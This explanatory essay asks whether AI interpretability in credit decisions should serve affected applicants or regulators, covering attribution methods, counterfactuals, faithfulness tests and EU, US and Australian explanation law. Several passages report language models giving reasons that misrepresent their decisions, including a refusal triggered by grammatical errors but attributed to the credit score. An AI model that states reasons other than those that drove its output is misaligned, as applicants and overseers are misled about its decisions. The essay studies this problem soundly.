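# Explaining AI to the people it affects and to regulators: whom interpretability should serve

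## The two readers and what each wants to know

Explainable AI is the effort to show people how an AI system arrives at its outputs. Banks, employers and public agencies use such systems to help make decisions about people, and two readers in particular ask for explanations. A person harmed by a decision wants to know why it was made and how to challenge it. A regulator, a public authority that supervises such decisions or the software behind them, wants to know whether the system as a whole is safe, accurate and lawful. These demands overlap only partly, and researchers and lawmakers disagree about which should come first.

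Suppose a lender passes a loan applicant's file to an assessment product that a software vendor has built on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The file contains payslips, bank statements, a covering letter and a credit report with an entry for missed payments, and the model reads all of it. The product returns a short summary and recommends refusal. A loan officer accepts the recommendation, and the lender sends a refusal letter. The missed-payments entry may be correct, or it may belong to someone with a similar name. Nobody at the lender has checked, and the applicant does not know that the entry exists.

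Lenders can already buy something close to this. Better, an American home-finance company, announced in March 2026 that lenders could run its underwriting engine inside OpenAI's ChatGPT. The company says software agents read the loan documents, apply the lending guidelines and return a "decision-ready status" in a median of 2 minutes and 24 seconds. The trade publication HousingWire reported that lenders can connect their own guidelines and pricing to the engine. In business lending, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), banks let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their rules.

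Five parties have a stake in the refusal. The applicant is the affected person, meaning someone about whom an organisation makes a decision with the help of an AI system, whether or not she uses the system herself. The terms for the companies come from the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, whose definitions *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives in simplified form. The product vendor is a provider, which develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The lender is a deployer, which uses the system under its own authority in a professional capacity. The model developer is also a provider, but of a general-purpose model rather than a lending product. *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (Nannini) lists giving documentation to companies that build on the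 model among the model developer's duties. The fifth party is the regulator, which is separate from the other four. The law still covers the product even though a loan officer made the final decision, because the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page includes systems that generate recommendations as well as decisions.

This division of labour leaves each party with only some of the facts. The lender holds the file and the lending policy. The vendor wrote the instructions that the model follows and knows how the product did on test files, if it ran any. Only the developer can study the inside of the model, unless it has published the weights. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of language models acting as mortgage underwriters, leaves open the policy question of which party is accountable when a lender relies on the reasoning of a third party's model.

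### Questions about one file and questions about all of them

The applicant has three questions. Why did this happen to me? Was the information about me right? How do I challenge it?

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that asking why the system denied someone credit is different from asking why that person is not creditworthy. If an applicant was denied because a stranger's missed payments were recorded in her file, "because of the missed payments" correctly answers only the first question. If she hears only that she is a poor risk, she will argue about her finances when she needs to get her record corrected.

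Her next step also depends on whether the entry is correct. If it is wrong, she wants contestation, which means challenging the decision as mistaken. If it is right, she may prefer recourse, which means accepting the refusal and changing her circumstances to get a different answer later, say by paying down a debt or asking for less. An explanation that helps with recourse can be useless for contestation. For example, advice to borrow less doesn't help someone challenge a decision based on another person's debts.

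The regulator's questions concern every file that the product has handled or will handle. How often does it get a decision wrong? Does it go wrong more often for some groups than for others? Did anyone test it before lenders began to use it, and on what files? Does it still behave as it did in those tests, now that the developer has updated the model or the lender has rewritten its guidelines? *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts the people around a machine learning system by role. Safety testers examine outputs that the system might produce, ideally before anyone deploys it, while auditors and investigators examine outputs that it has already produced.

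Answering one reader's questions does not answer the other's. Suppose the product wrongly refuses 2 in every 100 creditworthy applicants, and the loan officers it replaced wrongly refused 5. A regulator could reasonably approve of the change, but a refused applicant cannot tell from these rates whether she is one of the 2. A complete and accurate account of her refusal would not give the regulator an error rate, because it covers only one case.

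The two readers' interests overlap at one point. Pratama and Tseng (2026) observe in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* that when a lender turns someone down, the applicant in most jurisdictions gains a right to be told why, and the supervisor gains an interest in "whether the stated reason is the operative one". The applicant needs the stated reason to be the operative one just as much, but she has few ways to check.

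### Kinds of explanation

An explanation here is an account of a decision or a system that someone gives to a particular reader for a particular purpose. The refusal letter and a vendor's report to a regulator are both explanations. Interpretability is research into how a model produces its outputs, including research on its internal workings. In the loan case, researchers would try to establish what the model did with the missed-payments entry. Some writers instead use the word for a property. Tomsett and colleagues, for example, use it to mean the degree to which a given person gains, and can use, the information that a system offers.

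A local explanation covers one decision, while a global explanation covers the system's overall behaviour. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a local explanation in the form of a letter, which an AI model wrote for an applicant in a public dataset. The letter puts her credit risk at 70%, above the 25% limit for approval, gives the length of the loan as the strongest reason, and suggests asking for a term closer to 18 months. A global explanation might report how heavily the same system weighs loan length across all applicants, or how its refusal rates differ between men and women.

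Before a decision, a lender can tell applicants in general terms what its system takes into account, but it can give the reasons for a particular refusal only afterwards. Computer scientists make a related distinction between methods of explanation. *Get Your Act Together* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) describes ante-hoc explanations, which come directly from the workings of a model simple enough to follow, and post-hoc explanations, which a separate method infers after the model has produced its output. Ante-hoc explanations are true to the decision process by design, whereas post-hoc explanations may distort it. For a model as complex as the one in the loan example, however, only post-hoc explanations are available.

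Feature attribution is a family of post-hoc methods that score how much each input contributed to an output. The best known, SHAP, starts from the average prediction over all applicants and splits the difference between that average and this applicant's prediction among the inputs, so that the parts add up exactly:

prediction for this applicant = average prediction + contribution of missed payments + contribution of income + …

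LIME, another common method, feeds the model many slightly altered copies of the file, fits a simple weighted sum to the results, and uses the weights as the scores. Both methods work better on a table of named inputs than on a covering letter.

A correctly calculated explanation can still fail the applicant. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, work through a case from American lending, where a refusal notice must list the principal reasons. Suppose that delinquency (missed payments) adds 3 points to an applicant's risk score and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points, but only when they occur together. A SHAP-style method splits those 4 points evenly, 2 to each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. But correcting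 the credit-use figure alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed items. If that figure is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues add that scoring each input by what happens when it alone changes doesn't solve the problem. When either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, removing one leaves the penalty in place, so this method attributes the penalty to neither.

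A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change, rather than how much each part of the input contributed. For the loan, it might be that the lender would have approved the application without the missed-payments entry. Günther and colleagues give the example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, whom the bank advises to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to save the money over two years out of a higher salary. She is assuming that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and earns more, and that a balance above $14,000 is at least as good as exactly $14,000. With a complicated model, either assumption can be wrong, and she cannot tell from the advice whether it is.

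### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output. If the letter cites missed payments but the model's output depended on the applicant's postcode, the letter is unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an example close to the loan case, in which a language model assessed a request for $3,064 from an applicant with a credit score of 584. The model approved the application when it was written in flawless English. When the researchers added frequent grammatical errors and left the finances unchanged, the model refused it and gave the credit score as the reason. An applicant who received that refusal would find nothing to dispute, because the score is accurate and low. A single pair of applications could be a fluke, since a language model may answer the same question differently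 each time. Showing that grammar affects the decisions takes many such pairs, which a regulator could demand from a vendor but an applicant could hardly assemble.

Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define. One test, sufficiency, keeps only the cited reasons in the file and checks whether the model still refuses. Another, comprehensiveness, deletes the cited reasons and checks whether the refusal goes away. Suppose the model scores an application at 0.90 for refusal, and the letter cites missed payments. With only the missed payments in the file, the score is 0.88, so the letter does well on sufficiency. With the missed payments removed, the score is still 0.85, because the applicant's other debts would have led to a refusal anyway, so the letter does badly on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests, and a third that compares attribution scores with actual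 changes in the output, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the choice of test must be justified by the setting in which people will use the explanation.

Turning scores into prose can introduce further errors. Pratama and Tseng gave a language model the four strongest factors behind a credit prediction and asked for a short rationale. In the case they audited, the rationale described three of the four as raising the risk, although the scores showed them lowering it. That model was tiny by current standards, with 2.7 billion parameters, and the more capable model that wrote the letter about the 18-month term reproduced its scores without a mistake. But a fluent letter can match the scores and still misrepresent how the system made its decision.

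### An explanation is always for someone

Tomsett and colleagues argued in 2018 that one should ask to whom a system is interpretable, rather than whether it is. Gyevnar and colleagues give the example of a linear formula, which is about as transparent as a model can be. A person with some training can trace each output back to its inputs, but the weights will probably mean nothing to a layperson. Pratama and Tseng make a similar point about attribution scores, which neither the loan officer nor the applicant reads in raw form.

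A method can be right for one reader and useless to another. Martens and colleagues imagine a rejected applicant who receives a SHAP list of the 100 most important inputs, when she could have learned from a counterfactual that another $200 of income would have been enough. An auditor looking for a hidden dependence on postcode may find the long list more useful when it covers thousands of files, because the counterfactual describes only one applicant. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on the legal scholars Edwards and Veale, holds that attribution scores can be perfectly correct and still explain nothing meaningful to someone who cannot use them to challenge the decision or correct the record.

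The regulator mostly reads other kinds of documents. A model card is a developer's published report on a model's uses, tests and limits, and a system card is the longer form that developers issue for frontier models. In the loan example, the developer's system card would describe tests of the model in general and would be unlikely to cover how this vendor's product handles credit reports. A regulator would look for that in the vendor's technical documentation, the file on design, data, testing and limits that a provider must keep for the authorities. *Article 3*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines conformity assessment as a process of demonstrating whether a system meets the legal requirements. The provider or an outside body does this before the system goes on sale. A vendor's system could pass the assessment and the applicant's file could still contain a stranger's missed payments.

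Whom, then, should interpretability serve? People who work on the question give four answers:

- The affected person, who bears the consequences and is often the only one able to spot that a fact in the file is wrong.
- The regulator, because error rates and unequal treatment show up only across many cases, and an individual has neither the access nor the power to change the system.
- Both, through linked duties, so that an authority with deeper access can check the reasons that individuals receive, and individual complaints can show the authority where to look.
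- Developers and safety evaluators, who can make use of research on a model's internal workings now and can correct a fault before the model reaches any lender.

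## The case for explaining decisions to the people they affect

People who think interpretability should serve the affected person first argue that she needs reasons to respond to a decision. Without them, a loan applicant cannot contest a refusal or plan how to get a different answer. If the lender's rule is bad, she cannot argue against it because nobody has told her what it is.

### Informed self-advocacy

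In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have a moral right to explanations. The right protects an interest she calls informed self-advocacy, which involves three abilities: representing one's interests to whoever makes the rules, planning one's conduct to meet the rules, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Planning depends on accountability, because it makes little sense to spend years qualifying for something if a clerical error can undo the effort and nobody has to correct it.

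A right restricts what other people may do, so not every interest supports one. Vredenburgh, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, asks whether the interest is weighty and under threat, whether explanations protect it better than the alternatives would, and whether the burden is tolerable. She finds the interest weighty in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid and in which some have authority over others. One of her examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers and used in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the dismissed teachers could find no one to tell them why they had lost their jobs. By her argument, a bureaucracy with secret rules would violate the right just as a secret algorithm would.

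The decision-maker has to give people a causal explanation so they can plan and a normative explanation so they can object. A causal explanation includes the rule and what people in general can do to satisfy it. A normative explanation includes the rule and the main reasons for thinking it appropriate.

Vredenburgh defends the demand for reasons with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer turned him down. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal employment commission. Vredenburgh argues that most applicants, who do not have a lawyer for a father, need more than the little evidence that was enough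 for Behm, even if audits could supply such evidence more cheaply than explanations could. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score is unlikely to know that employers treat the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this use is doubtful. Unless the employer has to state why the score matters, she may not see that there is anything to contest.

Cost is a more serious problem for the argument. An explanation simple enough for a layperson may leave out what mattered, and an accurate one may need an expert to read it. Tailoring each explanation to its reader would help, but Vredenburgh concedes this would cost decision-makers too much. She therefore asks only for a high-level description of how inputs relate to outputs, with free expert help for people using it. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), which summarises her view, adds that the requirements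 are stronger when a decision distributes harms or entitlements than when it distributes benefits.

A general rule can expose an individual error. To detect welfare overpayments, the Australian government used an algorithm that spread a person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year. A seasonal worker who learned that rule could see that it credited her with earnings in periods when she had none. The loan applicant could do the same with a rule about missed payments, since she knows she has missed none. But this works only if the rule she reads is the one the system followed. In the test from *Biases in the Blind Spot*, where grammatical errors turned an approval into a refusal, a high-level description of the lending criteria would probably have included the credit score but not the grammar.

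### What would have changed the result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, ask organisations for something more modest. They too start from the affected person, who may want to understand the decision, contest it, or learn how to get a different one next time. They argue that none of these aims requires conveying the system's internal logic. They also doubt that anyone could convey it, since networks in 2017 already had more than ten million parameters and human working memory holds about seven items.

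They propose that organisations give people counterfactual explanations. An applicant who earns £30,000 might learn that she would have got the loan on £45,000. In general form:

The output was p because the inputs V had the values v₁, v₂, … If those values had been v₁′, v₂′, … and everything else had stayed the same, the output would have been p′.

Ideally, a counterfactual describes the smallest change that would give the other result, which Wachter and colleagues, borrowing from philosophy, call the "closest possible world". A computer can search for this change without anyone understanding the model. But which change is smallest depends on how one measures it, and the person may be unable to make that change. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several counterfactuals and considering which facts the person can alter.

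Holding everything else fixed in a counterfactual looks unrealistic, since a person who changes careers changes her income too. Wachter and colleagues accept this partly because they want people to use counterfactuals to check their own records, where an error in one field is usually unrelated to the other fields. If a loan applicant learns that the lender would have approved her without the missed payments, she knows which entry to check.

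The duty they have in mind would cover both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not a human took part. They expect companies to resist it less than a duty to disclose the algorithm, because a counterfactual can be given without revealing it.

Vredenburgh distinguishes her proposal from counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual describes what would have changed the model's output, whereas she wants people to know what generally brings about the outcome that the rule is meant to track, such as repaying a loan. An employer could truthfully have told Behm that a "green" score would have got him an interview, but he still would not have known whether the employer was justified in testing his personality. Counterfactuals are good at helping people find factual errors, but to challenge a bad rule, a person also needs the reasons for it.

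Consumer advocates are more interested in enforcement. BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, represents more than 40 national consumer groups and campaigned for the right to an explanation that is now in the AI Act. Its paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that a right to complain is ineffective if consumers cannot tell whether anyone has broken the law. BEUC wants consumers to ask the deployer for an explanation first and then, if the answer suggests a breach, complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. It also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give their reasons within a short deadline if they think they owe no explanation. BEUC expects these duties to deter companies from using discriminatory criteria, but it offers no evidence that they do. Some legal scholars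 regard the right as an illusory remedy.

### The dispute over the GDPR

European lawyers spent years arguing over whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already contained such a right. The GDPR places duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Where the controller relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

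Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require data controllers to tell people about automated decision-making, whether they collect the data from those people or get it elsewhere. The notice must include "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 15 lets a person ask for the same information later.

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, read the phrase about logic as raising the question of what it means to explain an algorithm's decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and the philosopher Luciano Floridi answered in 2017 that the GDPR contains no binding right to an explanation. As Wachter and colleagues restate the argument, the word "explanation" occurs only in Recital 71, in the non-binding preamble. Articles 13 and 14 call for an overview of intended processing, before there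 is any decision to explain. On this reading, a lender could comply with a general notice that a low credit rating may affect a customer's payment options. Other lawyers disagreed, including Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé, who argued that year for a "right to legibility". Article 15 was the difficulty for the sceptics, because a person can invoke it after a decision, when there is something specific to explain.

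A second gap concerned who had made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and supplies the score to banks. It argued that the bank made the decision and that SCHUFA only provided information. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this on 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank draws strongly on it. Otherwise nobody would give the applicant an explanation, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency would not have to explain a decision attributed to the bank.

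That ruling could matter to the loan applicant, whose lender bought its assessment product from a vendor. Article 22 may still cover the refusal even though a loan officer was involved. A court would consider how much the recommendation determined the result.

### Ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a mobile phone contract. The customer, identified only as CK, wanted a contract at €10 a month. The phone company refused because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had used an automated process to assess her as insufficiently creditworthy. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from disclosing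 anything more.

In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet, finding that it had not given CK enough information to understand how it had arrived at her score. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The judgment became final, but when CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused, saying the company had already met its obligation, even though it had told her nothing new since the judgment. CK challenged the refusal in a Vienna court, which had to work out what information the company must hand over.

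The court appointed an expert, who set out a minimum:

- the personal data about CK that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company had assigned to her on each factor
- the intervals within which the company gave different data the same value

To let CK check all this, the expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to add a list of scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The information CK had received, including a score, showed that she had very good credit, yet the phone company had concluded from the profile it relied on that she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court reasoned that the right of access is worthless if a company can send a false account and the recipient has no way to detect it. In 2022 it asked the Court of Justice what the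 GDPR requires.

On 27 February 2025, the Court held (case C-203/22) that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result in their case. Even if the system is complex, the controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, clearly enough for them to understand which data it used and to contest the outcome. The Court relied heavily on the purpose of Article 22 because, it said, a person who does not understand a decision cannot properly exercise her right to contest it. This reasoning is close to Vredenburgh's argument from accountability.

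The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result. This is essentially the counterfactual that Wachter and colleagues recommended in 2017, when they believed that no binding right existed.

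If Dun & Bradstreet had withheld CK's real profile, she could use her right of access to obtain it. The company would also have to explain why that profile differed from the result it had sent her. The words "actually applied" thus make faithfulness part of the legal standard. The Vienna court and its expert had wanted an explanation that CK could verify herself, but the Court did not require this.

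A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person sees. Companies can therefore still keep a formula from a customer, but only if the authority or court agrees. The GDPR lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need and binds their staff to professional secrecy. An Austrian law normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court found such a blanket exclusion incompatible with the GDPR.

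The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the case, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The Vienna court still had to decide what CK would receive, more than five years after the first judgment in her favour.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act explicitly includes a right to explanation, and the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives the current text on its *Article 86* page. The deployer owes the explanation, so the applicant in the loan example would ask the lender, even though the lender did not build the product and cannot look inside the model. The article gives her no claim against the vendor or the model developer.

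Article 86 requires the deployer to have taken the decision "on the basis of the output" of an AI system, but the decision need not be solely automated. This is its main advance on Article 22 of the GDPR. The wording covers a loan officer who reads a recommendation and accepts it.

Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include several used in hiring and public benefits. According to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, the list also covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud. Article 86 excludes one group on the list, the systems that help run critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply.

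The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, in a way that "they consider" harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That wording seems to let people ask for an explanation without first proving a violation.

She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The lender would presumably have to tell her that software recommended refusing the loan, that an officer accepted the recommendation, and that missed payments were the main reason. The wording does not expressly require the lender to explain how the model reached its recommendation. BEUC argues that the explanation should also help consumers discover whether a system used biased data or lacked proper validation. Those are facts about the system as a whole, which a lender may not have, and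 the phrase "main elements of the decision" does not seem to require the lender to supply them.

The last two paragraphs of Article 86 limit the right: other EU or national laws may make exceptions to it, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. BEUC takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply whenever the GDPR's right to an explanation does. If so, the GDPR governs solely automated decisions, and Article 86 governs those in which a person played a real part. BEUC also argues that the standard from the Dun & Bradstreet case should apply to Article 86, because both laws use the word "meaningful" and serve similar ends. This argument is plausible for how clear an explanation must be but weaker for what it must contain, since the GDPR requires information about the "logic involved", whereas Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role and the main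 elements of the decision.

It is hard to establish when the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act begins. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but only those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the amendment does not change the dates of obligations it does not specifically address. Formally, then, Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III. Until those rules apply in December 2027, a lender can argue that no system yet qualifies as high-risk, so applicants would be unwise to rely on the right before then.

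Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the start date only if the design later changes significantly. The preamble to the amendment extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model. A lender that buys an unchanged 2026 product in 2029 might therefore have no duty under Article 86 to explain its decisions to applicants. If the product runs on a frontier model, the exemption will depend largely on whether replacing the model counts as a significant change in design. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

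### Credit rules and the Australian approach

A European borrower may do better under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person made the final decision. The borrower can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and request a review. The directive does not cover mortgages, and it generally does not cover credit above €100,000. Within those limits, it gives her nearly everything she would seek under Article 86, whether or not the AI Act classifies the software as high-risk.

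American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. These requirements apply whether a person or a machine made the decision. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report, and the applicant can then get a free copy and dispute what is in it.

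That route may help someone whose file lists a stranger's missed payments more than any explanation of the model would, because it leads her to the incorrect entry. The list of reasons is less reliable. Shanklin and colleagues showed, with their example of interacting penalties, that a short list can leave out the figure whose correction would have helped most.

Australia has chosen general disclosure. The *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) from the OAIC, the country's privacy regulator, explains that organisations must describe automated decision-making in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026. According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, the duty applies when a computer program uses a person's information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it, and the decision could significantly affect that person's rights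 or interests. Even a spreadsheet with automated formulas can count as a program. The organisation must then publish the kinds of information its programs use and the kinds of decisions they make or help to make.

The duty applies widely, even when a human gives the final approval. But the loan applicant would learn only that the lender uses software on files like hers, which may help her decide whether to apply but is of little use in contesting a refusal. The new rules give her no reasons for her own refusal and no general right to have a human review it.

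### A chatbot's ordinary answers

All these rights concern decisions about people, which leaves out most of what people use AI for. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a tenancy agreement may be seriously harmed if the answer is wrong, yet none of these laws entitles her to know why the chatbot gave it. The AI Act does require providers to make clear that she is dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious, but this duty does not extend to explaining the answer. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that the duty has applied since 2 August 2026, whatever the system's risk class.

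The objection shows that the rights are narrow, but not that lenders and employers should be exempt. Vredenburgh's argument gives a reason to limit the rights roughly as the law does. The right she defends arises from the power that institutions have over people who cannot avoid them. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer about a rash has no such power, and its user can ask a doctor.

The distinction is harder to draw when an institution uses the chatbot. HopgoodGanim Lawyers explain that under the Australian rules, using AI to summarise a document will not generally trigger the duty, but it can if the summary substantially informs a significant decision. The summary in the loan file would probably trigger it. Suppose instead that the lender's chatbot wrongly tells a website visitor that she is not eligible, and she never applies. The lender could say it made no decision about her and so owes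 her no explanation. If other lenders do the same, she is in much the same position as the refused applicant, but has no letter to challenge.

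## The case for making regulators the main audience

To overturn a refusal through a right to an explanation, a loan applicant has to know about the right, ask the lender, understand the reply, notice what is wrong with it and complain to someone who can change the decision. People who would make regulators the main audience for transparency doubt that many applicants will get that far. They also argue that even an applicant who did all this would miss some serious harms, because no single case reveals them. These two claims are independent and need different evidence.

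### The transparency fallacy

Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm*, warn that relying on individual rights to an explanation risks a "transparency fallacy", because most people lack the time, resources and expertise to use those rights. They base this on what happened to consent in privacy law. Websites typically get consent by linking to a privacy policy and asking visitors to tick a box. Visitors cannot negotiate, there is little evidence that most of them read or understand the terms, and the terms often change. Privacy scholars call the belief that this process protects people the "notice and choice fallacy". Edwards and Veale add that explanations could prove even less useful than consent, because an explanation may mean too little to help even people with the time, resources and expertise to use it.

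Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that transparency leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and decide whether it matters. A person who does all this may then discover that she has no power to change anything.

The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings have since removed some of the legal obstacles that Edwards and Veale listed, though neither gave applicants more time or expertise. The comparison with consent is an imperfect analogy and provides no evidence about people who have received explanations. Unlike a website visitor who wants to get past a consent box, a refused applicant has lost something she wanted and has a good reason to read the letter.

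### Explanations that reassure

Someone who does use the right to an explanation may come away wrongly satisfied. In *A Procedural Sedative*, Metikoš (2025), who researches explanation rights at the University of Amsterdam, cites research on procedural justice showing that people can value information and participation even when neither affects the result. A company could exploit this by sending a considerate, sensible letter that leads someone to drop a complaint she should have won. Metikoš calls such an explanation a procedural sedative.

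He thinks the Dun & Bradstreet ruling makes sedatives more likely. He argues that because the Court excluded complex formulas from what companies must provide, the company selects and writes the whole explanation, even though it has an interest in avoiding blame. If the model is complex, the company may even have several explanations to choose from, since attempts to interpret the same model can produce contradictory accounts. He argues that claiming trade secrecy also gains the company time, because the authorities and courts that must settle the matter are already overwhelmed.

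He concludes that EU law provides "a right to an explanation, not a right to an accurate explanation". This goes too far, because an inaccurate account would not meet the Court's "actually applied" standard. But he is right that an applicant who never sees the technical details has little chance of discovering that the explanation is wrong. In an earlier comment, *Dun & Bradstreet* (2025), he called the ruling a pyrrhic victory for people who want to contest AI decisions.

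Metikoš wants to keep the right to an explanation. He hopes courts will interpret Article 86 of the AI Act as requiring organisations to use models simple enough to explain reliably and to give outside critics as much access as possible. His criticism supports the view that individuals cannot check explanations alone, but he wants to strengthen the position of both individuals and outside reviewers.

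### The gap that no applicant can see

The claim about harms is that many of them affect groups. Edwards and Veale observe that data protection law gives remedies to individuals, while algorithmic harms typically arise from the way systems classify groups. Suppose a lender uses the assessment product on 5,000 applicants from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 5,000 | 5,000 |
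| Approved | 3,000 (60%) | 2,250 (45%) |
| Refused | 2,000 | 2,750 |

The lender can send each of the 4,750 refused applicants a true reason, such as missed payments or too much debt. None of them can see the 15-point gap, because each letter covers only that applicant's file.

Comparing notes would not help much. If 20 applicants from each group got together, they would typically find about 12 approvals in group A and 9 in group B, a difference that could easily be luck. The usual measure of how far luck can move such a difference is its standard error. With n applicants from each group, it is

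√(0.60 × 0.40 / n + 0.45 × 0.55 / n)

With 20 applicants from each group, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, which is larger than the gap itself. With 5,000 from each, it is about 1 point, so luck is no longer a plausible explanation for the gap.

Even someone who collected all 4,750 letters could not establish the gap. She would count 2,000 refusals in group A and 2,750 in group B, but without the lender's records she would not know how many people in each group had applied. If group B had sent in 6,875 applications, its refusal rate would be 40%, the same as group A's.

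If the lender had approved group B at the same rate as group A, another 750 people would have received loans. Nobody can tell which of the 2,750 they would have been, so an individual applicant cannot easily show that the gap affected her. Edwards and Veale describe a similar problem with the right to have personal data erased. A person who dislikes what a model infers about people like her can withdraw her data, but this will probably make little difference to the trained model unless she persuades many others in her group to withdraw theirs too.

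The gap does not prove that the lender treated anyone unfairly. Applicants in group B might have lower incomes or larger debts. The regulator would still need to compare applicants with similar finances, find out which inputs produce the difference, and check whether another rule could predict repayment equally well while refusing fewer people in group B. This requires access to the files, and preferably to the software, as well as records of which group people belong to. It also requires some guesswork about repayment, since nobody knows which refused applicants would have repaid.

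Edwards and Veale want lawmakers to focus less on rights that individuals must invoke and more on getting better systems built from the start. They would also give regulators and non-governmental organisations the power to review the accuracy, bias and integrity of a system as a whole, and they mention a proposal for "an FDA for algorithms", modelled on the American agency that approves medicines. They still see uses for explanations, such as helping people understand more accurately how a system behaves.

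### A right to a well-calibrated decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asks whether people should be able to insist that a human rather than a machine decide their case. He writes mainly about decisions by the state, and about human review rather than explanation, but his argument is relevant to any remedy that depends on individuals coming forward.

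Huq begins with a case that seems to favour individual review. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq accepts that the case is troubling but thinks it can mislead, because a rule has to be judged by all the decisions it changes.

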